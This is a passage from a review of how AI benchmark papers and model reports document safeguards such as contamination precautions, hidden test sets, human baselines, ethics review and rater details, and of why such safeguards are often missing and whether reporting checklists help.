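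Only two of the 38 documents (5%) fully reported on leaks of the test items themselves, which required describing a specific precaution such as a search for overlap with training data, a canary string or a genuinely hidden test set. Another six mentioned the problem in less detail, bringing the total to 21%. Between 0% and 8% of documents fully reported on each of the other four routes by which answers reach a model, and no document covered all five. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that documents would report direct leaks far more often than most other kinds, but they found too little reporting to rank the kinds of leak.

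The coders agreed poorly as measured by kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the study's eight items, where 1 is perfect agreement. For some items, these values make the agreement look worse than it is. Suppose one coder enters "absent" for all of 29 documents and the other does so for 23. They agree on 79% of the documents, but kappa is zero because a coder who always enters "absent" would agree that often by chance. The real coders also had 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.00 for attention to public source documents. They mostly agreed that the documents didn't mention it, which supports the low rate for that item.

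The coders disagreed more seriously on the item about answers that a system finds during the test. They agreed on only 55% of documents, and ten of their 18 disagreements were about whether the item applied at all. The reported rate of 5% represents one of the 21 documents in which the system could reach outside information. One coder had wanted to exclude that document, which would have made the rate zero.

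Neither study counted hidden test sets separately. Four (7%) of the 60 widely used text benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' saturation study were private. But the study included only benchmarks with public documentation and up-to-date scores for several models. This would exclude any test that a company or government keeps entirely to itself, so 7% is a poor estimate of how common hidden test sets are.

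Two broader reviews did not count hidden test sets. One of them, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, with at least two of its authors reviewing each benchmark. One criterion was whether the makers had added a unique identifier, such as a canary string, or encrypted the questions. Only a few had, and the review cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and BIG-bench as pioneers. Benchmarks also earned points for making the test data, or the means of generating it, accessible, so a fully private benchmark could lose points. Reuel and colleagues say they intended the framework for public benchmarks.

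The other review, by Bean and colleagues, examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. It advises benchmark makers to hold some questions back, but it didn't record how many had done so. It did record that 164 benchmarks provided a training or validation set alongside the test set. Researchers often call such a test set "held out", meaning that nobody should train on it, even if anyone can download it. The 164 benchmarks, more than a third of the total, therefore can't be counted as having hidden test sets.

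### Human baselines

Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed included a human baseline, meaning they compared models with people. The papers came from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts divided up the rest. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

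When two reviewers coded the same random sample of 46 papers, they agreed only about 80% of the time on whether a paper had a human baseline. The true rate could therefore be quite different from 32.4%, depending on the kind of mistakes they made. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, 80% agreement would imply that each reviewer was wrong about 11% of the time and that the true rate was about 27%. If their only mistakes were to overlook baselines, perhaps in an appendix, each would have missed about 30% of them, and the true rate would be about 46%. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

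Kang and colleagues found a higher rate among 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. They used the January 2026 list from VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that handle images. A language model helped find the relevant passages, and the researchers checked every entry by hand. Fifty-two papers had no human baseline, and another 28 (27.7%) gave a human score but not the number of people who took the test.

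That leaves at most 21 papers, about a fifth, that gave both. STREAM's minimum for a human baseline includes stating the number of participants, so most of these papers would fall short of it even if their tests were excellent.

The difference between the two rates doesn't show that researchers who work with pictures take more care than those who work with text, because the two studies selected benchmarks differently. Kang and colleagues looked at benchmarks that a popular toolkit had already adopted, while Bean and colleagues included benchmarks that may have hardly been used since publication. Benchmarks with a human baseline may be more likely to attract users. The two studies also covered different years.

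Neither review separates clinicians from lay people. Chen and colleagues looked only at medical benchmarks, but their nearest criterion is whether the makers provide results from "baseline models or human performance" for comparison, so a paper could meet it by comparing one model with another. None of these studies shows how many medical benchmarks include doctors' scores.

### Ethics review

The two main counts of ethics review date from 2021, and neither covers papers published after 2020. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, examined 6,776 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Of the 703 that used crowdworkers, 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics review or an exemption. None of the 141 from 2015 and 2016 did, compared with ten of the 369 (2.7%) from 2019 and 2020. Pay came up more often, in 122 of the 703 papers (17%).

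It is unclear how many of the 703 studies needed ethics review. In about 34% of the tasks, workers labelled text or other data, in 43% they judged it, and in the other 23% they produced something themselves, such as a story or a translation. Many of these workers were not human subjects under Kaushik and colleagues' narrow interpretation. Shmueli and colleagues find it harder to say who is a human subject, because workers' decisions about what counts as hate speech can reveal their politics, and Mechanical Turk automatically shows researchers how long each worker took.

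The reporting rate for ethics review depends on how many of the 703 studies needed it. If all of them did, the rate is 2%. If only one in ten did, and the 14 that mentioned review were among them, the rate would be about 20%.

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched a wider range of language-technology conferences, journals and workshops for terms such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form". Fewer than 0.8% of papers published since 2006 had sought ethics approval, and just under 1.3% of those published since 2016. They read 210 of the matching papers and judged that 94% had obtained approval. However, 29 of the 210 mentioned only a consent form and didn't say whether a committee was involved, so at most 181 (86%) gave explicit evidence of review.

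Their percentages are shares of all papers, including those with no participants, raters or personal data. This helps explain the contrast with CHI, a conference on how people use computers, where about 35% of papers mentioned ethics review. More than 65% of CHI papers include a user study, so many more of them would have had a reason to seek review. The datasets and evaluation track at ACL 2020, one of the main language-technology conferences, is a closer match to benchmark research. One of its 42 papers had obtained ethics approval, though some of the other 41 may not have needed it.

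Santy and colleagues also studied 58 conference and journal papers in more detail to see what their ethics approval covered. Of these, 24 had approval for collecting data and 20 for labelling it, but only seven had it for gathering material from websites or social media, and one for reusing existing data. Researchers in this field thus seem to have thought of ethics review mainly as something for people they dealt with directly, rather than for people whose online posts they used.

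Some authors may have had ethics approval and not mentioned it in the paper. Santy and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, but they base this on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. Checking it would require asking a sample of authors or their institutions.

The two studies also give quite different figures for 2020. Santy and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of papers sought approval, which would be about 13 of the 779 papers at ACL if the rate held there. Shmueli and colleagues found only five mentions at ACL and another large conference, EMNLP, combined. But they considered only papers with crowdworkers, and a search of all papers would also find studies that recorded volunteers' speech or eye movements.

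Newer papers often include a conference checklist with a question about ethics review, but the answers don't always show whether a study was reviewed. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that remember personal information, answers "Yes" and then explains that its makers sought no review. Three unpaid annotators had marked models' answers about invented people. The checklist question covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks and whether they obtained approval. The "Yes" may refer only to the risks, but anyone counting answers would record the study as reviewed.

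*OmniToM* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of what different people believe, again uses the narrow interpretation and answers "N/A" on ethics review because its makers did not study their annotators. A count of papers without ethics review would include this one, even though its makers have a reasonable case that they didn't need it.

Both papers would also match a search for "review board", because the phrase appears in the checklist question. Anyone who repeats the 2021 keyword search on recent papers will have to read the matches, because checklist text could raise the measured rate steeply without any increase in ethics review.

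### Raters and patients

The newest and largest audit of rater reporting, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. It counted tasks rather than papers because one paper may use experts to write an answer key and crowdworkers to grade replies, but describe only the experts properly.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read every paper and recorded 26 categories of information, including how the researchers recruited raters, what they paid them and which personal characteristics they reported. To check the model, the team coded 41 papers by hand, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time. The model's agreement with the final human answers was 0.606 on a scale like kappa's, compared with 0.585 between two people working separately. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person,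 but neither figure is high, so some details it recorded as missing may be in the papers.

Papers frequently reported how researchers recruited their raters, what expertise the raters had and how much material they labelled. They often left out pay, language proficiency, training and demographic characteristics. Reporting improved over the period, but it was weaker when raters were evaluating models' output. These gaps are a particular problem for benchmarks with free-text answers, because raters' judgements may determine the score or be used to check an AI grader.

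Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers for their sample by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that don't emphasize their use of raters would be less likely to appear, and may also describe the raters less fully. They compared this sample with a random one from the same conferences and years and found mostly modest differences, averaging no more than 5.2 percentage points.

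The available counts for patients measure how representative the data are, not how often papers report demographics. Chen and colleagues judged that 37 of their 56 medical benchmarks (66%) were insufficiently diverse or representative, although vague documentation could have contributed to that judgment. A paper could give the age, sex and ethnicity of every patient and still fail because nearly all of them were young men from one city.

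Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies in which one AI model graded another's medical output. Only one tested the AI grader for demographic bias. That is worrying, but it isn't a rate of demographic reporting, because researchers can test for bias without reporting the demographics of patients or raters, or report them without testing for bias.

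The same review shows why the choice of denominator matters. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts in checking the AI grader, so marking them down for omitting the experts' ages or specialties would be the wrong criticism. The other 36 studies used a median of three experts.

### The figures side by side

| What was counted | Source | Sample | Who coded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
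| Addressing contamination | Chen and colleagues | 56 medical benchmarks | A language model, then three researchers | 49 did not (88%) |
| Precautions against leaks | Angulo and colleagues | 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside reports | Two outside coders; an author settled disputes | Direct leaks: 5% in full, 21% at all; all five routes: none |
| Private test sets | Akhtar and colleagues | 60 widely used text benchmarks | 23 researchers | 4 (7%) |
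| Unique identifiers or encryption | Reuel and colleagues | 24 AI benchmarks | At least two authors for each | "A few" |
| Human baseline, text and images | Bean and colleagues | 445 papers, 2018–2024 | 29 experts | 32.4% had one |
| Human baseline, picture questions | Kang and colleagues | 101 papers | Researchers, with help from a language model | 52 had none; 28 more gave no number of participants |
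| Ethics review or exemption | Shmueli and colleagues | 703 crowdsourcing papers, 2015–2020 | The authors | 14 mentioned it (2%) |
| Ethics approval | Santy and colleagues | All language-technology papers in the venues searched, 2006–2020 | Keyword search, with matches checked by hand | Under 0.8% |
| Details about raters | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers, 2018–2025 | A language model, tested on 41 hand-coded papers | Demographics and pay often missing |
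| Tests of AI graders for demographic bias | Li and colleagues | 49 healthcare studies | The review team | 1 (2%) |

### Why an average would mislead

These figures can't be combined into a rate that describes benchmarks in general. For example, 32.4% of the papers in one sample and 48.5% in the other had a human baseline. The average of the two rates is about 40%, but pooling all the papers gives about 35% because the first sample is much larger. A combined rate would mostly reflect how many papers each team had time to read, and adding a third team's review of 2,000 robotics papers could change it substantially.

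The reporting rate for a safeguard depends on which papers are included in the denominator. Shmueli and colleagues found that 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers, or 2%, mentioned ethics review. As a share of all 6,776 papers at the conferences they surveyed, the rate is 0.2%. The lower rate makes the field look ten times worse, but only because it includes papers that did not use crowdworkers.

Reported rates also depend on what counts as reporting. Among the documents that Angulo and colleagues studied, the rate for direct leaks is 21% if brief mentions count and 5% if they don't. Reuel and colleagues award 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it and 5 for acknowledging it without meeting it. An average of 5 points could therefore mean that a third of the benchmarks fully met the criterion and the rest ignored it, or that all of them acknowledged it without meeting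 it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues deal with part of this problem by counting only the details relevant to each task. A task's score is the share of those details that the paper reports. They expect some details, such as the number of raters, for every task, but count five demographic details only when the task involves subjective or social judgements. A paper that reports six of ten general details and no demographics would score 60% if its raters had checked drug doses, but 40% (six out of 15) if they had judged whether replies were offensive.

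This makes scores fairer, but someone still has to decide what is relevant. For example, a rater's first language might affect their judgement about a drug dose if the instructions were in English.

The papers' dates also matter, especially for ethics review, because a rate for 2015 to 2020 describes papers written before many current conference rules and can't be taken as the rate for 2026. Combining the samples from Bean and colleagues and Kunilovskaya and colleagues could count some papers twice, because both drew on ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

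None of these studies counts all four safeguards in the same papers. Chen and colleagues come close, with criteria on contamination, comparisons, patient privacy and representative data. But a paper can meet the comparison criterion by using other models instead of people, and it can protect patients' privacy without having a committee review the study.

Separate counts for each safeguard don't show whether the same papers lack several of them. Suppose that 32 of 100 benchmark papers have a human baseline and 12 address contamination. If the two were unrelated, about four papers would do both. The number could be as high as 12 if careful groups tend to do everything, or zero if groups with limited money choose one or the other. To measure the overlap, an audit would need to code all four safeguards in every paper and record "did not apply" separately from "not reported".

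## Why are the safeguards often missing?

Many researchers have counted missing safeguards, but few have asked authors why they left them out. Most evidence about the causes comes from a few sets of interviews, one survey and a comparison between AI and psychology. No single explanation fits all of this evidence, and some popular explanations rest only on opinion.

### What the safeguards cost

Suppose the group with the 500-question benchmark wants three clinicians to answer every question. At six minutes per question, that takes 150 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the clinicians would cost $22,500, not including recruitment or an ethics application. Three people would also make a weak baseline, because if clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about 25 points either way.

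The group could get a better baseline for less money by having nine clinicians each answer a different random set of 100 questions. This would take 90 hours, cost $13,500, and shrink the margin to about eight points. Many small groups still couldn't pay that much, but some of the apparent cost comes from assuming that every clinician must answer every question.

Experts may also need paid time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on judgement in experimental research. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the test, or 96 to 384 hours in total.

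Experts can be hard to find even when there is money to pay them. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who build datasets. One had offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to recruit them, though that rate may be too low for a radiologist.

A hidden test set requires staff time for as long as it is in use. Anyone can test a model on public questions, but a group that keeps its questions private has to run or supervise every evaluation. If the group tested 30 models a year and each took three hours of staff time, five years of testing would take 450 hours, three times as long as the clinicians' work. These numbers are guesses, but a research grant could easily run out while models still need testing.

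Researchers cite expense and lack of time when asked. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them for *More than Marketing?*, and many said the expense of human annotation was a significant deterrent to thorough manual evaluation. In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 49 researchers, 21 of whom had built programming benchmarks, and found that researchers often knew about good practices but skipped them because of limited time or other constraints.

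Some omissions would have taken almost no time or money to avoid, so cost can't explain them. Adding a canary string takes minutes, and giving the number of raters takes half a sentence. Yet *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of language-technology papers that used human evaluation, found that 23% did not report how many annotators took part. Of the 49 picture-question benchmarks with a human baseline that Kang and colleagues examined, only one reported a time limit for the people tested. Some of the others may have set no limit, but saying so would have taken only a few words.

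### Openness against secrecy

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers reproduce its scores and use it in their own work, but it also exposes the answers. AI researchers have mostly chosen to publish. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet. Popular benchmarks now draw millions of downloads and evaluations. Benchmarks still helped the field advance, so researchers probably had little reason to change.

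Conferences also reward authors for releasing their data. For the 2026 evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS, authors had to submit any data in final form with the paper and give reviewers a working link. The track did not require full publication. Some of the hosting platforms that NeurIPS recommends offer private previews or restrict access to approved users, though data on OpenML, which it also recommends, had to be public at submission. Authors can therefore limit who sees their questions during review, but people outside their group still have access to any private questions they submit.

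Guidance for benchmark makers can contain the same conflict. Cao and colleagues reviewed 672 code benchmarks and criticised the 79.8% that did not address contamination. They also considered open-source release a fundamental requirement, and criticised the 14.7% that were not open source and the 2.2% that were only partly released. Some of the 14.7% had dead links, which is a real fault. But if the group with the 500-question benchmark hid 200 questions to prevent leaks, it would do better on contamination and worse on openness.

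Open benchmarks plausibly attract more users, but none of these studies tests this. Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether anyone had adopted it.

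The conflict also doesn't explain many of the omissions. A group can publish some questions and hide the rest, and a canary string is useful because the files are public.

### Privacy, habit or no occasion?

Privacy can make demographic reporting difficult. One person whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed said that asking raters about some characteristics might be illegal in certain countries. Companies that supply raters may also refuse to tell researchers who the raters are or where they are located, so the researchers can't report those details.

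Psychologists face similar difficulties but report much more. Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared AI papers that used crowdworkers with papers from psychology journals and from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The comparison below covers only studies of the workers' own behaviour, where AI researchers and psychologists did roughly the same kind of work.

| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Mentioned ethics review | Reported demographics |
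|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 22 | 45% | 45% |
| ICLR, 2018–2021 | 9 | 0% | 22% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 95 | 24% | 64% |
| CHI, 2022 | 49 | 47% | 73% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 254 | 73% | 94% |

The psychologists all recruited through Mechanical Turk, the platform AI researchers used most, and 94% of them reported demographics, so privacy can't explain most of the gap. Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out that crowdsourcing platforms make this data available, so they regard its absence as the researchers' choice.

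NeurIPS papers seem to mention ethics review less often than psychology papers partly because they report different kinds of work. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 10% at NeurIPS mentioned review, compared with 72% in psychology. Among behavioural studies alone, the gap shrinks from 62 percentage points to 28. Only five of the other 121 NeurIPS papers (4%) mentioned review. Many of their authors may have believed that they didn't need it because they weren't studying the workers, and some were right under a narrow reading of the US rules.

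That explanation works less well for the AI journals, where the gap with psychology falls only from 61 points to 49, and for ICLR, where the gap doesn't shrink at all. The NeurIPS figure is based on only 22 papers, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt also considered whether companies, which may know less about ethics review than universities, caused the gap, but their data did not clearly support this. They suggest two further causes: AI researchers have a shorter history of working with human participants than psychologists or medical researchers, and computer science departments may teach too little research ethics. Both are reasonable, but the study didn't test them.

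AI researchers can get ethics approval when they recognise that people are the subject of a study. Hardy and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all obtained it for their interviews. These teams chose to study research practices, so they may be more careful than most. Still, ethics review may be missing because researchers aren't in the habit of asking whether a rater or test-taker is a participant too.

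### Rewards for new work

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark problems and link poor documentation partly to the lower status of work on datasets than work on models. They also describe a culture that values fast publication and high scores, in which the rewards for publishing new models conflict with careful evaluation. They add that few people who use benchmarks provide the resources needed to check the results.

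Eriksson and colleagues gathered these criticisms but did not test whether the rewards cause the omissions. They started from one well-known critical paper, followed its references and the papers that cited it, and repeated the process. They left out most papers that only introduced a benchmark. The agreement they found shows that the explanation is popular among critics, who often read and cite one another.

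Of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed, four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to, partly because of weak incentives and the time and resources required. One had intended to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive when he got no feedback on whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, found new data hard to obtain. The fifth did update his benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated "expiration date" because he expected models to learn any question he published.

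In contrast, developers in industry said their companies constantly change their internal evaluations in response to user logs and feedback. Perhaps people keep a test up to date when someone depends on its results. But companies also have more money and fresher data than most academic groups, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. And a sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, can't show how common any of these reasons is.

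Ignorance is a weak explanation for contamination among the developers interviewed, because they raised data leaks even though the interviewers tried to keep the discussion on changes in what counts as unsafe. Cao and colleagues did find gaps in researchers' knowledge. In their survey, 16% did not know that benchmark data needed cleaning, and more than 40% considered it unimportant to record the hardware and software used. But neither practice is one of the four safeguards.

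The field moves so quickly that maintaining a benchmark may not seem worthwhile. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks being "created and solved with clockwork regularity". Cao and colleagues counted 61 new benchmarks for reasoning about code in 2025, up from 19 in 2024. A group that expects its questions to be too easy within a year has little reason to plan five years of private testing.

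There is less evidence that peer reviewers seldom ask for safeguards. Zhao and colleagues write that reviewers might demand high agreement between raters even when a dataset is meant to capture disagreement. This suggests that reviewers ask for what they are used to, but it is a general remark without figures. None of these studies counted how often reviewers ask about baselines, leaks or ethics approval. In 2026 NeurIPS broadened its datasets and benchmarks track to treat evaluation as a research subject in its own right. That could make careful testing easier to publish, but the new description doesn't show that reviewers' demands have changed.

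### One doctor's benchmark

The causes are easier to separate in a single case. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote all the questions and ran the tests without outside funding. He published 30 of the questions and held back the other 112.

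No clinicians took the test. At the rates assumed earlier, three GPs would need about 43 hours and cost about $6,400, which is little for an AI company but a lot for a doctor with no funding. Lack of money is therefore a likely reason for the missing baseline, though Epstein doesn't mention it. The models correctly answered 56% of the questions about prescribing subsidised medicines, and he acknowledges that without a clinician baseline nobody can say whether this is better or worse than ordinary practice.

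A fair baseline would also take some thought. In Epstein's experience, prescribing software supplies most of these details, so GPs answering from memory would probably do worse than they do at work. But a baseline might have helped him find a mistake sooner. He had taken one answer, about preventing repeated rheumatic fever, from an outdated source, and nineteen models lost the mark for giving the current answer before he noticed. A GP who knew the current guideline might have caught it.

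The lack of ethics review has a different cause. Epstein sought none because he used no patient data and had no human participants. He wrote the questions from published rules, and an automatic check rejects any question labelled as coming from another source. This is a good reason, but it holds partly because the study has no clinician baseline. Epstein says that adding one would require ethics review before it began.

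Epstein's test set became less secure because of the tools he used. He tested 25 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to many companies' models, and turned off data collection by those companies. In October he tested three Claude models by sending all 112 held-out questions through a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which offered no such control over individual requests. Epstein discloses this and accepts that he can't guarantee Anthropic won't train on the questions. He plans to retest the three models through OpenRouter, which will make their scores more comparable with the others, but Anthropic has already received the questions.

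Claude Code imposed the limit, but Epstein could have avoided the exposure by sending only the 30 public questions or waiting until he could use OpenRouter. Price was probably not the obstacle, since running a few hundred short questions typically costs only a few dollars.

Some other gaps would have taken little work to close. Epstein recommends putting a canary string in the public questions and publishing a code computed from the hidden ones, so that others can check for contamination later, but he had done neither. He also didn't record how many of the 20 questions about urgent symptoms concerned children. He did label the 20 questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health as he wrote them, so he could report the models' accuracy on these questions (79.5%) separately from the rest (69.8%).

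| Gap in AusClinBench | Likely main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician baseline | Money | About $6,400 for a small one, plus ethics review |
| No ethics review | Logic: nobody took part | Nothing, unless people take part later |
| Hidden questions sent without data controls | Tools | A different route, or new questions now that these are exposed |
| No canary string or published code | Planning | A few minutes' work |
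| Patients' age group not recorded for urgent symptoms | Record-keeping | One label for each question |

### When an omission is reasonable

A benchmark that only ranks models can do without a human baseline. Everyone Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to compare models, and few treated a score as an absolute measure of ability. In research, beating earlier models was often enough. An author writing for that audience may sensibly spend money on better questions instead of a baseline. The missing baseline becomes a problem when the author claims that a model performs like an expert, or when a hospital manager wants to know whether a score of 83% is good enough.

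Other omissions can be reasonable. For example, a benchmark may have no fixed questions to hide, or so few raters that reporting their ages could identify them. Readers need to know the reason, because otherwise they can't tell a sensible decision from an oversight.

Angulo and colleagues explain why they sought no ethics review for their own audit. Two outside coders applied a published manual to public documents, and the researchers recorded nothing about the coders except the codes they assigned. The coders' agreement to take part is on file. Some universities might still require a review because the study also measured how consistently the two coders worked, but the explanation is detailed enough for readers to judge the decision.

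*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who omit a human baseline to support their reason with details or evidence. The group with the 500-question benchmark could write that no clinicians took the test because testing three would have cost $22,500 and the whole budget was $10,000. It could add that the scores therefore rank models but don't show how any of them compares with doctors. If a supplier refused to reveal the raters' countries, the group could report the refusal. If the group believed ethics review didn't apply, it could name the person or office that made the decision.

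Angulo and colleagues warn that disclosure can replace the safeguard, because authors can write that they controlled a leak without giving evidence. Excuses for missing safeguards can be just as uninformative, since "limited resources" could appear in almost any paper. Readers can check a more specific reason by comparing a stated price with a stated budget, or by asking a named ethics office whether it made the decision.

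## Do checklists and reporting standards change what is reported?

Authors are more likely to explain a missing safeguard if asked. Several checklists and reporting standards now cover some of the four safeguards, but none of the five compared here clearly covers all four.

The NeurIPS conference rejects papers that leave out its checklist. TRIPOD-LLM is a guideline for studies that develop, adjust or evaluate language models in healthcare. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for benchmark makers with their review of 445 papers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is for developers' reports on dangerous capabilities. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers published scores and shows readers which details are missing.

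| Instrument | Hidden test set | Human baseline | Ethics review | Who the people were | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | No question | No question | Risks to participants and any approval | Instructions and pay, but not demographics | The conference, at submission |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Only the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data | Any comparison with people, other models or other standards | The committee's name, and consent or its waiver | Assessors' qualifications and demographics, annotators' background, patients' characteristics | Journals that choose to require it |
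| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Keep some items back | No item | No item | Raters' demographics | Nobody |
| STREAM | No item, but asks for a sample question | Details, or a reason for having none | No item | Graders and baseline participants | Nobody, though outsiders can score a report |
| Evaluation Cards | Held-out items and contamination | Baselines, not necessarily human | Human subjects and ethics | No separate heading | Nobody; the site displays the gaps |

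NeurIPS has the most power over authors, but its checklist doesn't ask about two of the safeguards.

### When the answer is "not applicable"

Two questions on the NeurIPS checklist concern crowdworkers and human subjects. Question 14 covers the instructions and pay that crowdworkers or participants received, and question 15 covers risks and ethics approval. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. According to the guidance, "not applicable" means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

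Sometimes "not applicable" is plainly the right answer and needs no further explanation. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) tested whether AI systems reuse the mathematical tools they create. The study had no human participants, so they answered "not applicable" to both questions.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis with 24,750 invented cases, is a less clear example. Two clinical experts rated 220 of the cases for realism and accuracy. The paper answers "yes" to question 14 because of these experts, but "not applicable" to question 15 because the experts were also authors. The second answer is probably right on Kaushik and colleagues' narrow reading of the US rules, since the ratings are about the cases, not the experts. But readers can't tell whether an ethics office agreed. Under the guidance, authors should state any approval they obtained,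 but they don't have to say who decided that they needed none.

*Periodontitis Risk Assessment and Prevention Planning*, which had a similar task, did get approval from the ethics committee of a dental school in Amsterdam. Three specialists in gum disease gave their consent and reviewed assessments by AI models and by people. The study also used real patients' X-rays, so the team had more reason to seek approval.

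Authors can also answer "not applicable" to questions that apply to every study. Del Castillo Suero, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)*, had AI models judge the severity of diabetes in artificial patient records. Their completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist has "NA" for ethics approval, which is reasonable because the patients aren't real. It also has "NA" for funding and conflicts of interest, although one author works for the drug company GSK. From "NA" alone, readers can't tell whether the authors had no conflicts or skipped the item.

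### Three model reports and 635 benchmarks

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that the paper's three researchers had helped write. For most evaluations, two of them scored the report independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

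Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but no single evaluation came close to meeting that many. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any evaluation, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another, so reporting could vary even within a company.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, which favored the model. Even so, readers of the original report could not tell from it that the model was near expert level.

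None of the reports gave a sample question. Anthropic's included a private 33-question test about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One question, with dangerous details removed, would have helped them without exposing the rest.

The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the results can't show whether the standard changes what companies report. Later reports could be scored in the same way and compared with these results.

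In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

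Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually had nothing to check a score against. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for.

The study also found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation, or three of 28 fields. This probably understates how much benchmark makers publish, because the website takes most of its descriptions from automatically generated summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark may therefore score badly because it had no summary, even if its makers wrote a thorough paper. The three main findings also don't include separate counts for the four safeguards.

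### What happened in clinical trials

Medicine offers a better test of whether checklists work, because researchers have used them for longer and journals can refuse papers that don't comply. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, dates from 1996. Its CONSORT-AI extension added 14 items in 2020, such as which version of the AI system the trial used. These items show how authors respond to a checklist, although they are different from the four safeguards.

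Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial satisfied 90% of the full checklist. They counted items that didn't apply as satisfied, which raised the figure. Compliance was much lower for some items, such as the one on the AI system's version, which only 20% of trials met.

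Only two of the 52 journals that published these trials required CONSORT-AI, and one other recommended it. The two trials in the journals that required it satisfied every item, but two trials are too few to show that the requirement was the cause.

More journals required the older CONSORT checklist. The median reporting score was 92% for the 30 trials in those journals and 82% for the 35 trials in journals that required neither checklist. However, trials in journals that required the older checklist also scored seven points higher on the AI items, which that checklist doesn't contain. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from other differences between the journals or their authors.

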